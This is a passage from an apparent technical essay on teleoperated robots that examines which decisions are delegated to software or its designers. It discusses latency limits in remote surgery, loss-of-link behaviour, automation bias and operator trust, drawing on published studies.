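The third property helps distinguish the software's decisions from the designer's. In the same study, participants steered the gripper to a point in front of an object and pressed a button, which sent the gripper forward about two inches and closed its fingers. The software computed the path to that point as the arm moved, but someone had chosen the two-inch distance beforehand. Kim and colleagues admit that there is no clear way to measure how open a robot's behaviour is, since its program always determines what it does in a given context. For a single decision, though, an assessor can change the scene and see whether the robot's action changes.

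### Decisions that are easy to overlook

The operator's command rarely identifies an object completely. A mouse click marks a point on a flat image, and the software has to decide which object that point refers to. It may pick the lid when the operator meant the jar.

Contact force is easy to miss because most commands do not specify it. A "close" button does not set how hard the gripper squeezes, so somebody has to choose the force, and a force that suits a steel bolt may crush an ampoule.

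The approach path includes the movement of the whole arm, not just the gripper. The arm that Collier and colleagues used has seven joints, one more than it needs to set the gripper's position and angle. The extra joint lets the elbow swing while the gripper stays still, and participants, who steered the gripper in three dimensions, had no control for it. This hardly matters on a clear table, but in a partly collapsed building the elbow could knock down a shelf that never appeared in the gripper camera's view.

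The display affects every later choice. Software influences which options the operator considers when it outlines only some objects, crops the video or holds back low-confidence warnings. Operators can't object to a warning they never see, as they could to a bad path on the screen.

A confirmation prompt involves at least two decisions besides the one the operator is asked to make: how long to wait for an answer and what to do if none comes. The robot is at level 5 for that action if no answer means "cancel", and at level 6 if it means "proceed". At level 6, an operator who was looking at another screen has approved the action without knowing it.

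Someone must decide in advance what the robot will do if it loses its link to the operator, because the operator can't control it during the outage. The robot may freeze, hold its position, retreat or finish the job. Freezing can be dangerous, for example when an arm is holding a heavy load above an injured person. The decision is partly the operator's if they can choose the behaviour before each job; otherwise, it is made by whoever wrote the default.

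Software can also intervene after the operator's last command. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* compares two powered surgical staplers. One fires when the surgeon activates it. The other measures the tissue first, will not start if the tissue is too thick or too thin, and stops partway if it becomes too thick. The surgeon gives both the same command, so a list of decisions must continue past that command to show how the staplers differ.

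### A test for delegation

A decision is delegated to the software or its designer if the outcome would be the same whatever the operator might reasonably want, given the same situation and the same output from the software at that moment, such as its guess, plan or warning.

In the two-bottle failure, the robot goes to the nearer bottle if the operator steers gently, even when the operator wants the other one. The operator can still force it to the other bottle by steering hard, so the choice is not fully delegated to the software. It would be fully delegated if α were fixed at 0.8 and the joystick were too weak to cancel the software's command.

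The test should count only what the operator could do in the time available and with the information on the screen. An override three menus deep does not count if the gripper closes in half a second. A cancel button counts for little if the screen doesn't show that the software has picked the wrong object.

Often the operator can stop the robot but cannot make it do what they want instead. An assessor should record this as a veto, which is of little use when the robot is halfway through a task that has to be finished.

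The answer also depends on when one applies the test. The operator can still pick any object a minute before a grasp but no longer has that choice a tenth of a second before it. The decision is the operator's if, at some point, they could have changed the result and knew the options.

This test does not separate the software's decisions from the designer's, because neither depends on the operator's wishes. Changing the scene while the operator's wish stays the same does separate them. If the grip force rises for a heavier object, the software is choosing it. If the force stays the same, a designer probably fixed it. The operator can look up a fixed force in the manual and refuse to use the robot on thin glass, but learning what force the software will choose takes trials on many objects.

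### A test for consequence

Most delegated decisions are harmless, and there are too many for an assessor to investigate them all. The assessor can identify the consequential ones by asking how bad the worst realistic result of a wrong choice would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the operator could notice and react before it became permanent.

A decision is consequential if it could cause serious harm or if there is too little time to undo it. The second condition would include a small scratch on a table, so the people responsible for the job need to agree beforehand on a level of damage below which they will leave a decision off the list. Under the first condition, choosing a route through a contaminated room is consequential if the route could expose someone to radiation, even if the operator has ten minutes to object.

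A robot's degree of autonomy does not determine which decisions are consequential. According to Chinzei, one of the most important messages of the IEC report is that a higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily mean a higher risk, nor a lower degree a lower risk. The same preset grip force is trivial when the robot sorts laundry and critical when it picks up a detonator. The list of consequential decisions therefore has to be specific to the robot and its job, and has to be revised when the job changes.

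### One click, ten decisions

Suppose an operator uses a robot arm in another building to fetch glass vials from a bench. The screen outlines the objects the software recognises. The operator clicks on a vial, the software highlights the object it has selected, and the arm starts three seconds later unless the operator cancels. The gripper closes in half a second at a preset force, and the arm lifts as soon as the software classifies the grip as secure. A stop button works throughout, but the operator needs about a second to notice a problem and press it. If the link fails, the arm finishes the grasp.

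| Decision | Function | Who makes it | Could the operator get a different result? | Consequential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which objects to outline | Monitoring | Software | No; only outlined objects respond to a click | Yes, if the arm could hit an object the software missed |
| Which vial the click meant | Selecting | Operator, as the software interprets the click | Yes, by cancelling in time and clicking again | Yes, if the vials hold different chemicals |
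| Whether to start | Selecting | Operator for three seconds, then the designer's timer | Yes, if the operator is watching | Yes |
| Where to grip the vial | Generating and selecting | Software | Veto only | Yes, if the neck is fragile |
| Which path the gripper takes | Generating and selecting | Software | Veto only | Yes, if it passes close to other vials |
| Where the elbow goes | Generating and selecting | Software | Veto only, and only if a camera shows the elbow | Disputed; depends on what is nearby |
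| How hard to squeeze | Selecting | Designer | No | Yes; the glass can break before the operator reacts |
| Whether the grip is secure | Monitoring | Software | No; the lift starts at once | Yes; the arm may drop the vial |
| What to do if the link fails | Selecting | Designer | No | Yes, if someone has reached onto the bench |
| How much current each motor gets | Executing | Software | No | No, provided the arm moves as planned |

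This robot would probably rate level 6 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, because it acts unless the operator cancels. That rating describes the decision to start quite well, but it doesn't cover the four consequential decisions in the table that the operator has no control over: the outlines, the grip force, the check on the grip and the behaviour when the link fails.

Some of these decisions are easy to return to the operator. If the arm waited for a second click, the operator alone would decide whether to start. An on-screen setting would also let the operator choose the grip force, but an operator who cannot feel the vial might choose a worse force than the designer did, and a gripper that senses slipping might do better than either. The IEC lists faster reactions, more consistent procedures and lower overall risk among the reasons for adding autonomy. The table shows who makes each decision,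 and the software may be the right one to make it.

### Motor control and the disputed cases

One objection is that operators delegate something to every machine. Motor controllers adjust the current many times a second, which no operator could do by hand, and nobody thinks this reduces the operator's authority. If adjusting the current counts as a delegated decision, the term may seem too broad to be useful.

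Motor current appears in the table because it is delegated, but it fails the consequence test. Any pattern of current that produces the planned movement gives the operator the same result, so no operator has a reason to prefer one over another. A broken controller could fling the arm across the room, but that is a malfunction, which ordinary safety engineering deals with. The list is for choices that a competent operator might want to make differently even when the robot is working as designed.

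Some hard cases remain. Chinzei describes the da Vinci surgical robot as totally controlled by the surgeon, although it filters out hand tremor. That description seems fair, since surgeons do not want their tremor reproduced. It would be less fair if the filter also removed a small, quick movement that the surgeon intended.

The stapler that measures tissue is harder to classify. If it won't start, the surgeon loses little as long as another device is within reach, but if it stops partway, it may leave an unfinished line of staples in the patient. One surgeon may be grateful that it stopped and another may want to carry on, and the consequence test doesn't settle which of them is right. By that test, though, the decision is serious enough that the surgeon should know the stapler can make it before picking it up.

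Assessors can also disagree about probability. The imaginary arm's elbow might strike something once in ten thousand grasps, and whether that matters depends on what it would strike and who would be hurt. When assessors disagree, it is better to keep the decision on the list. Checking whether the operator has time to intervene takes some effort, but much less than dealing with an accident after nobody checked.

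## Checking whether latency leaves the operator time to decide

The operator in the vial example has three seconds to cancel a wrong choice and needs about one second to notice it and press the button, not counting latency. If the picture of the highlighted vial takes one second to reach the screen and the cancel command takes another second to travel back, the operator has no time to spare. With any more delay, the cancel command arrives after the timer has started the arm, so the operator has lost the power to decide even though the software is unchanged.

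If the arm starts its timer only after the operator's screen confirms that the highlight is showing, the operator again has the full three seconds to decide. This change would not help with the gripper, which closes before the operator could react even without latency.

### Where the delay comes from

Latency is the delay between the operator moving a hand and the screen showing the result. A sensor reads the hand's position, software filters the reading and may infer a goal from it, and the network carries the command to the robot, whose motors take time to respond. A camera records the movement, an encoder compresses the video, the network carries it back, and a decoder and screen display it. The operator then needs time to notice the result, decide what to do and move a hand. Latency does not include this reaction time, but the robot may keep moving during it, so any calculation of the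 time available has to count both.

The network often adds less delay than the equipment at either end. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery*, measured the delays for a surgical robot in Sanya that surgeons controlled from Beijing, nearly 3,000 km away. The round trip over the network took about 50 milliseconds (ms), but about 170 ms passed between a surgeon's hand movement and its appearance on the surgeon's screen. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* reports a network delay of 4 to 10 ms between hospitals 150 km apart, while the picture took more than 90 ms to get from the camera to the screen.

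Software can add as much delay as distance does. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) reports that a filter needing less than a millisecond of computing time can add more than 200 ms of lag. For example, a filter that smooths out tremor by averaging the last 400 ms of hand positions computes each average almost instantly, but its output trails the hand by about 200 ms. The team also found that the slowest robot part needed for a task, typically the gripper, waist or base, determines the task's effective latency.

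A maker's latency figure is of little use unless the maker says which parts of the loop it covers. An assessor can check the figure by filming the operator's hand and the screen in one shot, then counting the frames between the hand's movement and the matching movement on the screen.

### Jitter, packet loss and short breaks

Networks send data in small bundles called packets. Jitter is the variation in delay from one packet to the next, and packet loss is the share of packets that never arrive. Operators can learn to allow for a steady delay, but jitter makes it hard to predict when the robot will respond. A system can reduce jitter by holding early packets back until late ones arrive, but this makes the delay longer.

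Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, compared several kinds of network fault on a simulated surgical robot. Fifteen engineering students completed 180 trials. In each trial, a student picked up six pegs in turn, passed each from one gripper to the other and placed it on a new pole. The software disrupted the commands sent to the robot but not the video sent back, so a real link with the same faults would probably be harder to use.

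| Link | Average time per peg | Collisions in about 90 transfers | Successful transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22.1 s | 0 to 3 | 99–100% |
| Half of all packets lost | 36.2 s | 6 | 95.5% |
| Average delay of 500 ms | 47.9 s | 26 | 92.2% |
| Frequent breaks of up to 1 s | 47.4 s | 20 | 95.5% |
| Frequent breaks of up to 2 s | 64.3 s | 13 | 97.7% |

Losing half the packets slowed the students much less than losing the link completely for about half the time. During complete breaks, they made small movements to check whether the robot was responding again. The shorter breaks caused more collisions than the longer ones, and Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the shorter breaks being unpredictable. These differences don't show up in an average loss rate, so an assessor should ask how long the breaks last and how they are spaced.

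### How far the robot moves before a correction arrives

The basic calculation is:

distance travelled = speed × total delay

The longest delays reported in two recent studies of remote surgery were 47.5 ms and 378 ms, though the 47.5 ms figure includes only network delay. A surgical instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels about 1 mm in 47.5 ms and 7.6 mm in 378 ms. It travels 3.4 mm in the 170 ms that Wang, Ai and colleagues measured from hand to screen.

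A vehicle travelling at 1.5 m per second covers 2.25 m before it starts to brake if the delay and reaction time total 1.5 seconds. If it then slows by 1.5 m per second every second, it needs another 0.75 m to stop.

The same calculation gives a speed limit. Suppose a surgeon must be able to stop an instrument within 3 mm, with a latency of 378 ms and a reaction time of 250 ms. Ignoring the time the instrument takes to slow down, it can move no faster than about 4.8 mm per second.

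For each consequential decision on the list, an assessor can estimate the time between the first visible sign of a problem and the moment the result becomes irreversible. The operator can intervene only if that time is longer than latency, reaction time and stopping time combined. A person expecting a signal may react in a fifth of a second, but recognising an unexpected problem takes longer. With a three-second delay, an operator can still choose which room a robot searches, but cannot stop its gripper from crushing something it has just touched.

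### Moving and waiting

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators who faced a delay adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy of their own accord. It makes the cost of delay fairly predictable, because each wait lasts about one delay plus one reaction:

extra time ≈ number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

With a delay of 3 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a task with ten waits takes about 32 seconds longer than it would without delay. Operators can save time by making longer movements between waits, but then errors have longer to build up before anyone sees them.

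Moving and waiting preserves the operator's authority as long as nothing important happens during the wait. Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014), in *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, had people guide a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. When the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, people moved and paused, which took longer but kept the arm on the path. When they had to keep a set pace instead, accuracy tended to fall substantially, and some could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. An operator can usually pause while moving an arm above a laboratory bench, but often can't while driving a vehicle in traffic or operating on a bleeding patient.

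Shared autonomy can also defeat the strategy of stopping to wait for the delayed picture. Under the three blending rules that Zhou, Yang and colleagues tested, the model controls the robot alone whenever the operator lets go of the controls, so it would take control of the arm each time the operator stopped to wait. The arm that Collier and colleagues used moves only while the operator pushes the joystick, so letting go would stop it, but only after the command had crossed the link.

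### What the surgical studies found

The only randomised trial of remote surgery did not vary the delay. In *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (*The BMJ*, 2026), Wang, Xia and colleagues assigned 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery to remove the prostate or part of a kidney. The remote surgeons worked from 1,000 to 2,800 km away, with average round-trip network delays of 20.1 to 47.5 ms. Their robot was the same model as the one in Sanya, so if it added the same delays, the surgeons worked with a total delay of about 140 to 170 ms.

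The researchers counted all 36 remote operations as successful, compared with 34 of the 36 local ones. A remote operation would have counted as a failure if a local surgeon had taken over. The researchers estimated that the success rate was 2 percentage points higher for remote surgery. It could plausibly have been up to 3 points lower, well within the 10-point shortfall they had agreed to accept.

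These totals include estimated results for nine patients who withdrew. Only 32 patients had remote surgery. None of those operations failed, but a true failure rate of about 9 per cent would still be plausible. The one observed failure, in the local group, happened when equipment crushed a cable before the operation began. Every surgeon had performed more than 500 robotic operations, and a second console stood ready in the patient's operating room. The trial is good evidence that experts with a backup can operate over a fast, steady connection, but it does not show how much delay they could tolerate.

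In *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues (2026) varied the delay. Surgeons at two universities 681 miles apart performed 26 operations on cadavers, 12 to remove the gallbladder and 14 to free part of the colon. The robot contributed 50 ms of delay and the cable about 28 ms. The researchers added up to 300 ms to imitate a satellite link, for totals of 78 to 378 ms. A senior surgeon's ratings of performance stayed high and showed no relation to delay.

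The colon operations became faster as the delay grew. Delay is unlikely to help a surgeon, so practice or the order of the operations may have affected the times and could have hidden some harm from the delay. Cadavers do not bleed, so the study did not test the emergencies in which a third of a second might matter most. One bile duct injury occurred in a poorly preserved cadaver, and the researchers did not attribute the injury to an error in dissection.

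Stephen Bartlett, who leads the project, told the University of Illinois Chicago that the often-quoted limit of 150 ms is "just conjecture" and that nobody had done real experiments on how much delay surgeons can tolerate. He fairly criticizes any single limit but overstates the lack of evidence, because several groups had tested the effect of delay in experiments using simulators and animals.

In experiments on live pigs by Wang, Ai and colleagues, surgeons completed all 108 operations remotely. In tests of latency, six experienced surgeons were able to operate with delays of 170, 270 and 320 ms, but reported significantly more effort and time pressure at 320 ms than at 170 ms. The researchers did not test longer delays because of the implications for human patients, so they did not find the delay at which surgeons fail. Lost packets caused two breakdowns.

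### Why the limits disagree

Proposed latency limits for remote surgery range from 100 ms to 700 ms. The 700 ms limit comes from an early experiment between Baltimore and Singapore, described in *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications*. The limits differ partly because they don't all count the same delays. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) counted the delays from the network and video coding but left out the robot's mechanical delay, which they said is usually less than 100 ms. Their 100 ms limit could therefore mean a total delay of nearly 200 ms between the surgeon's hand movement and its appearance on screen.

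How much delay an operator can tolerate also depends on the task. Nankaku and colleagues had 34 people, from medical students to senior robotic surgeons, move sticks, rings and a rope on a platform that slid back and forth 12 times a minute, roughly as an organ moves with breathing. Participants were slower with a 70 ms delay than with none. Earlier experiments with stationary targets had suggested that operators could tolerate longer delays, which makes sense, since waiting for the picture helps less when the target moves in the meantime. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites a review that also links longer completion times to overshooting. With a small delay, the hand approaches a target about as fast as usual, but with a longer one it overshoots and swings back.

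Perez, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of delay on telesurgical performance*, tested 37 surgeons on a simulator, first without delay and then with an assigned delay of 100 to 1,000 ms. Compared with their first attempt, the surgeons were slower at delays of 300 ms or more and made more errors at 500 ms or more. Few finished at delays above 700 ms. Only a handful of surgeons were tested at each delay, and because the attempt without delay came first, improvement with practice could have hidden smaller effects.

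An operator's effort may rise before performance falls. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, recorded the brain activity of ten people driving a simulated robot. Signals associated with mental workload changed between delays of 100 and 200 ms, but speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Measuring only driving performance would therefore have led to a higher latency limit.

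| Study | People or operations | What the delay figure counts | Range | First clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nankaku and colleagues | 34 people, moving platform | Network and video coding | 0–300 ms | Slower at 70 ms |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 people, simulated vehicle | Delay added to commands | 0–500 ms | Brain activity at 100–200 ms; driving at 200–300 ms |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15 students, simulated pegs | Delay added to commands | 100–500 ms | Significantly slower at 300 ms |
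| Perez and colleagues | 37 surgeons, simulator | Simulated communication delay | 100–1,000 ms | Slower at 300 ms; more errors at 500 ms |
| Wang, Ai and colleagues | 6 surgeons, live pigs | Hand to screen | 170–320 ms | More effort at 320 ms |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 26 operations on cadavers | Robot and network | 78–378 ms | None found |

Experienced operators can tolerate longer delays. In the study by Nankaku and colleagues, surgeons who perform robotic surgery worked about as fast with a delay of 100 ms as students and junior doctors did without one. The tolerable delay can also depend on the operator's role. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, surgeons receiving instruction could follow it with a delay of 150 ms or more, but the surgeon giving the instruction needed a delay of less than 150 ms.

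The two studies also differ in how much the delay varied. Bartlett and colleagues used a line with almost no jitter, while Zhang and colleagues made the delay vary from packet to packet, as it does on a mobile network. A surgeon who copes with a steady 300 ms delay may not cope with one that varies around the same average.

*Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026), written by an international panel, recommends a total latency below 300 ms and ideally below 200 ms, with little or no jitter and almost no packet loss. This is a reasonable minimum requirement for a network, but whether the latency leaves the operator enough time still has to be calculated for each decision. A delay of 200 ms may be short enough for choosing where to place a stitch but too long for stopping a blade beside an artery.

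### Ways of working with delay

Designers can respond to delay by slowing the robot, changing what the operator sees, or letting the robot do more by itself. Each response affects different decisions.

Motion scaling makes the robot's movement smaller than the operator's. At a scaling factor of 0.2, a 10 mm hand movement moves the instrument 2 mm. If a surgeon's hand moves at 20 mm per second and the delay is 378 ms, the instrument travels 1.5 mm before the surgeon sees it start to move, compared with 7.6 mm without scaling.

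In *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025) had ten novices hit targets on a screen with a mouse under delays of up to 750 ms. When there was a delay, scaling factors of 0.4 and below reduced their errors. The lowest factors also slowed them down, except at 750 ms, where overshooting at full scale took so much time that scaling down was no slower. In a second experiment, with a real surgical robot, people worked faster with larger factors but pressed harder on the equipment.

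The best factor varied from person to person, so Lim and colleagues built models that select one for each user and delay. The operator still decides where the instrument goes, but the selected factor limits how fast it can get there. The selection depends on how somebody has weighted safety against speed. A surgeon who wants precision while cutting may want speed as soon as a vessel bursts, and can make that choice only if the factor can be changed during the operation.

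A predictive display shows immediately where the robot should end up, so the operator can steer without waiting for the video. ROTEX's ground operators worked this way. The operator still issues every command, but judges its effect from the software's model of the scene. If a block has slipped out of the gripper but the model still shows it in place, the operator may start lifting before the video reveals the mistake. Lim and colleagues consider both predictive displays and supervisory control unsuitable for unstructured surgery, because both need accurate models and tissue responds to tools in complex ways.

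Software can also lower picture quality to limit delay. The system that Wang, Ai and colleagues tested compresses the video more heavily when the network can carry less data, so the delay stays about the same. Surgeons could still stop bleeding at 1 to 5 megabits per second, but bleeding from a vein took more effort because blood hid the source and the blurred picture made it harder to find. At 0.7 megabits per second, they struggled to identify tissues. The software blurs the picture to avoid adding delay, even when a surgeon searching for a bleeding point might prefer to wait for a sharper one.

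Local reflexes are a robot's automatic responses to its own sensors, such as easing off when contact force rises. They work equally fast at any distance because the signal never crosses the network. The Maniformer team compared force control with stiff position control on tasks involving contact, but did not test the effect of a long link. Force control succeeded every time, while position control succeeded 80 to 87 per cent of the time. Force control also cut peak contact force by 55 to 71 per cent. With a local reflex, the robot controls how hard it pushes, a decision the operator could not have made in time on a slow link. But an operator who needs to force open a jammed door cannot do so unless they can raise the force limit.

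Supervisory control delegates the most to the robot, which sets the path and timing and makes the small corrections. On a link with a delay of several seconds, this can increase the operator's authority over the result, because an operator who isn't steering has time to compare goals and check the plan. But the operator can no longer change their mind during a movement, so an assessor should check that the robot stops for approval before doing anything irreversible.

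### When the link breaks

For loss of link, designers usually choose among stopping, holding, retreating and continuing.

Stopping the robot ends its movement and may also cut power to its motors. According to Zhang and colleagues, telesurgical systems typically halt the robot this way. Stopping suits a slow vehicle on level ground, but an arm without brakes may drop its load when it loses power, and a drone falls if its motors stop.

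Holding keeps the motors on and the robot in position. This protects the load, but a gripper also keeps squeezing whatever it has caught. In surgery, the patient's breathing keeps moving the body against an instrument that no longer follows the surgeon's hand.

Retreating takes the robot back along its path or to a safe place. It can help a robot recover the signal, since the link worked a few metres back. But the route may no longer be clear, and withdrawing an instrument that is gripping tissue could tear the tissue.

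Continuing means finishing the current movement or the whole task. It may be best when a half-finished action is more dangerous than a finished one, for example when a vehicle is crossing a railway line. But the robot is then acting on a decision the operator can no longer withdraw, even if a person steps in its way.

None of these behaviours is always safe, because the right one depends on what the robot is holding, what is around it and how long the connection will be down. If the robot chooses from its sensor readings, the software makes a consequential decision when nobody can correct it. The operator keeps that decision if they can set the behaviour before each stage of a job, such as "hold" while carrying and "retreat" while exploring, and remember to update it.

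Someone must also set how long the robot waits before it treats the link as lost. If a vehicle keeps following its last speed command for two seconds, it travels 3 m at 1.5 m per second before the chosen behaviour begins. A much shorter limit would make the robot halt at every brief fault. The robot should monitor the video feed to the operator as well as the incoming commands, or it may keep following commands from an operator whose screen has frozen.

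In surgery, another person can take over. The panel convened by Fong and colleagues recommends having a qualified surgeon on site, and in the operating room for the critical parts of high-risk operations. It also recommends automatic switching to a second network. The panel wants the network to work 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Those minutes could still come during the most delicate part of an operation, so it also wants teams to rehearse communication failures.

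When the link returns, a robot that copies the absolute position of the operator's hand may lunge to catch up if the hand moved during the break. Robots that copy only changes in position can resume from where they are, as long as they discard any commands that piled up while the link was down. In either case, the robot should stay under its loss-of-link behaviour until the operator has seen a current picture and deliberately taken control again.

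## Checking whether the operator will notice and correct an error

An operator who has three seconds to cancel a wrong choice may still fail to do so. To correct an error, the operator has to notice it, understand what the robot is doing and have the skill to steer the robot out of trouble. Automation bias, loss of situation awareness and loss of manual skill can each prevent this. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

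Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking. Following the system's wrong advice is an error of commission. In the vial example, the operator would make this error by letting the arm start after the software had highlighted the wrong vial, even though the label was clearly visible on the screen. Missing a problem because the system did not report it is an error of omission, such as assuming the bench was clear because the software had outlined nothing else on it.

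Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening around the robot and what is likely to happen next. Operators tend to lose it when they are "out of the loop", watching software do the work. They may see at once that the robot has stopped, but need half a minute to work out what it is holding and why it turned left.

Manual skill fades without practice. An operator who has lost it may spot an error, understand it and then make it worse.

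### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

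Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may control the process no better than a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual.

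The operator also needs to know the current situation, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't get that time.

Watching for problems is also hard. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. If the designers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

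Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A robot's software might correct for a dragging wheel so well that the operator sees nothing unusual until the wheel seizes. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

The argument fits supervisory control of robots closely. It fits shared autonomy less well, because an operator using a joystick keeps watching and practising. However, the operator practises only the parts of the task that the software doesn't do. If the operator brings the gripper near an object and the software does the grasping, the operator gets no practice at grasping but has to do it by hand when the software fails.

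### Evidence from screens and cockpits

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely of several possible causes was the shift from actively working things out to passively taking in information.

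That is a reason to let the operator make some of the decisions, but this may not be enough. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that recovery was harder when automation carried out the actions.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. They concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. An assessor should therefore ask what else the operator has to do while the robot works, because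 someone who also answers a radio and fills in forms has good reason to look away from a robot that is nearly always right.

Most of this evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and computer screens, and some of it may not apply to a person steering a robot. Steering with a joystick lets the operator check the software continuously. In the two-bottle failure, the operator needed no alarm because they could see that the arm wasn't going where they steered it. But this check covers only what the operator is steering. Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at to do their job, but may miss it in others. Similarly, a person guiding a gripper could miss the robot's elbow drifting towards a shelf.

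### Robot arms that make mistakes

*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Krishnan and Li, 2023) tested 13 people on a real robot arm, first with reliable software and then with software that made planned mistakes. Participants watched the arm through two camera views and put three coloured objects into matching boxes in a set order, which took three grasps and three placements.

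Under manual control, operators moved the arm with a hand-held controller. Under shared control, they brought the gripper close to an object or box and pressed a button, and the software did the precise grasping or placing. Under supervisory control, the software did everything while the operator confirmed its actions or stepped in to correct them.

| With reliable software (averages) | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
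|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Estimated physical workload | 76% | 58% | 26% |
| Estimated mental workload | 77% | 50% | 33% |
| Share of time looking at the relevant parts of the screen | 71% | 63% | 48% |

Twelve of the 13 participants liked supervisory control best. It was the fastest and easiest method, and they watched the robot least when using it.

The researchers built one to three errors into each trial of the second study. The software went for the wrong object or box, or missed a grasp or placement, and participants had to step in before confirming the action. They succeeded in 73 of 78 trials with shared control and 71 of 78 with supervisory control, so they caught the great majority of the errors in both modes.

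The conditions made this fairly easy. At least one action in six was wrong, the task was short, and participants had no other job. Most were experienced video game players. Under similar conditions in the experiment by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, people who could take over also did well with a model that usually failed by itself. People evidently correct software well when they see it fail often, but neither experiment tested how well they do after a thousand correct grasps in a row.

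In the study by Lin and colleagues, 12 of the 13 participants still preferred supervisory control when errors were occasional. When errors were frequent, five still preferred it and five preferred manual control. One participant liked high autonomy because "I can focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable". Parasuraman and Manzey linked this kind of competition for attention to complacency. Some participants felt that shared control kept them more engaged and better able to catch errors, but a difference of two failed trials is too small to confirm this.

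Twelve of the 13 were also more willing to use the software if it missed a grasp than if it picked the wrong object, because a missed grasp took less effort to fix. Willingness to rely on a robot may therefore depend more on how much effort its errors take to fix than on how dangerous they are.

### Following a robot that has already failed

Trust calibration aims to make people rely on a system about as much as its reliability deserves. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) found that seeing a robot fail may not stop people from trusting it too much. Each participant first followed a guide robot in an ordinary task. The researchers then staged an emergency with fire alarms and artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide people badly only minutes before. In a further trial, the robot pointed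 to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers could stop people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself, and that some people still followed it.

Participants may have followed the robot out of politeness rather than trust, or because they guessed that the fire was not real or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. They were also mostly young university students. All 13 participants who had seen the robot fail beforehand followed it, but with so few people, a true refusal rate of about a fifth is still plausible.

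None of the participants was operating the robot, whereas an operator knows more about the machine and has controls to correct it. The result applies best when an operator under pressure receives a recommendation, such as a route through a smoke-filled building, and has no quick way to check it.

### What assistance improves

Despite these risks, there is good evidence that assistance prevents accidents. In *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping* (Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012), 48 people used a remote robot to pick household objects out of clutter, each randomly assigned to one of four control methods. People who directly dragged the gripper grasped an average of 3.7 objects in ten minutes. Those who chose only the final grasp and left the movement to the software averaged 6.2, and those who also received suggested grasps averaged 6.1.

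Both of these assisted groups had fewer major collisions than the direct-control group, even though the planning software caused seven. An assessor who looked only at the collisions caused by the software would wrongly conclude that direct control was safer.

Designers also hope that assistance frees the operator's attention for judgement, but the evidence for this is weaker. People in the four groups reported about the same mental workload. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly in *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm in the next room along a path on a screen for ten seconds at a time, while tapping a rhythm from memory. The blending weight α was 0 or 0.2 in the low-autonomy condition and 0.6 or 0.8 in the high-autonomy condition. If assistance freed attention, people should have tapped more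 accurately when α was high.

With high autonomy, people reported less workload and more trust, and the arm followed the path more closely. But their tapping didn't clearly change, and neither did their pupil size, which responds to mental effort. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Some participants also said high autonomy made the steering more interesting, so they may have put any freed attention back into steering.

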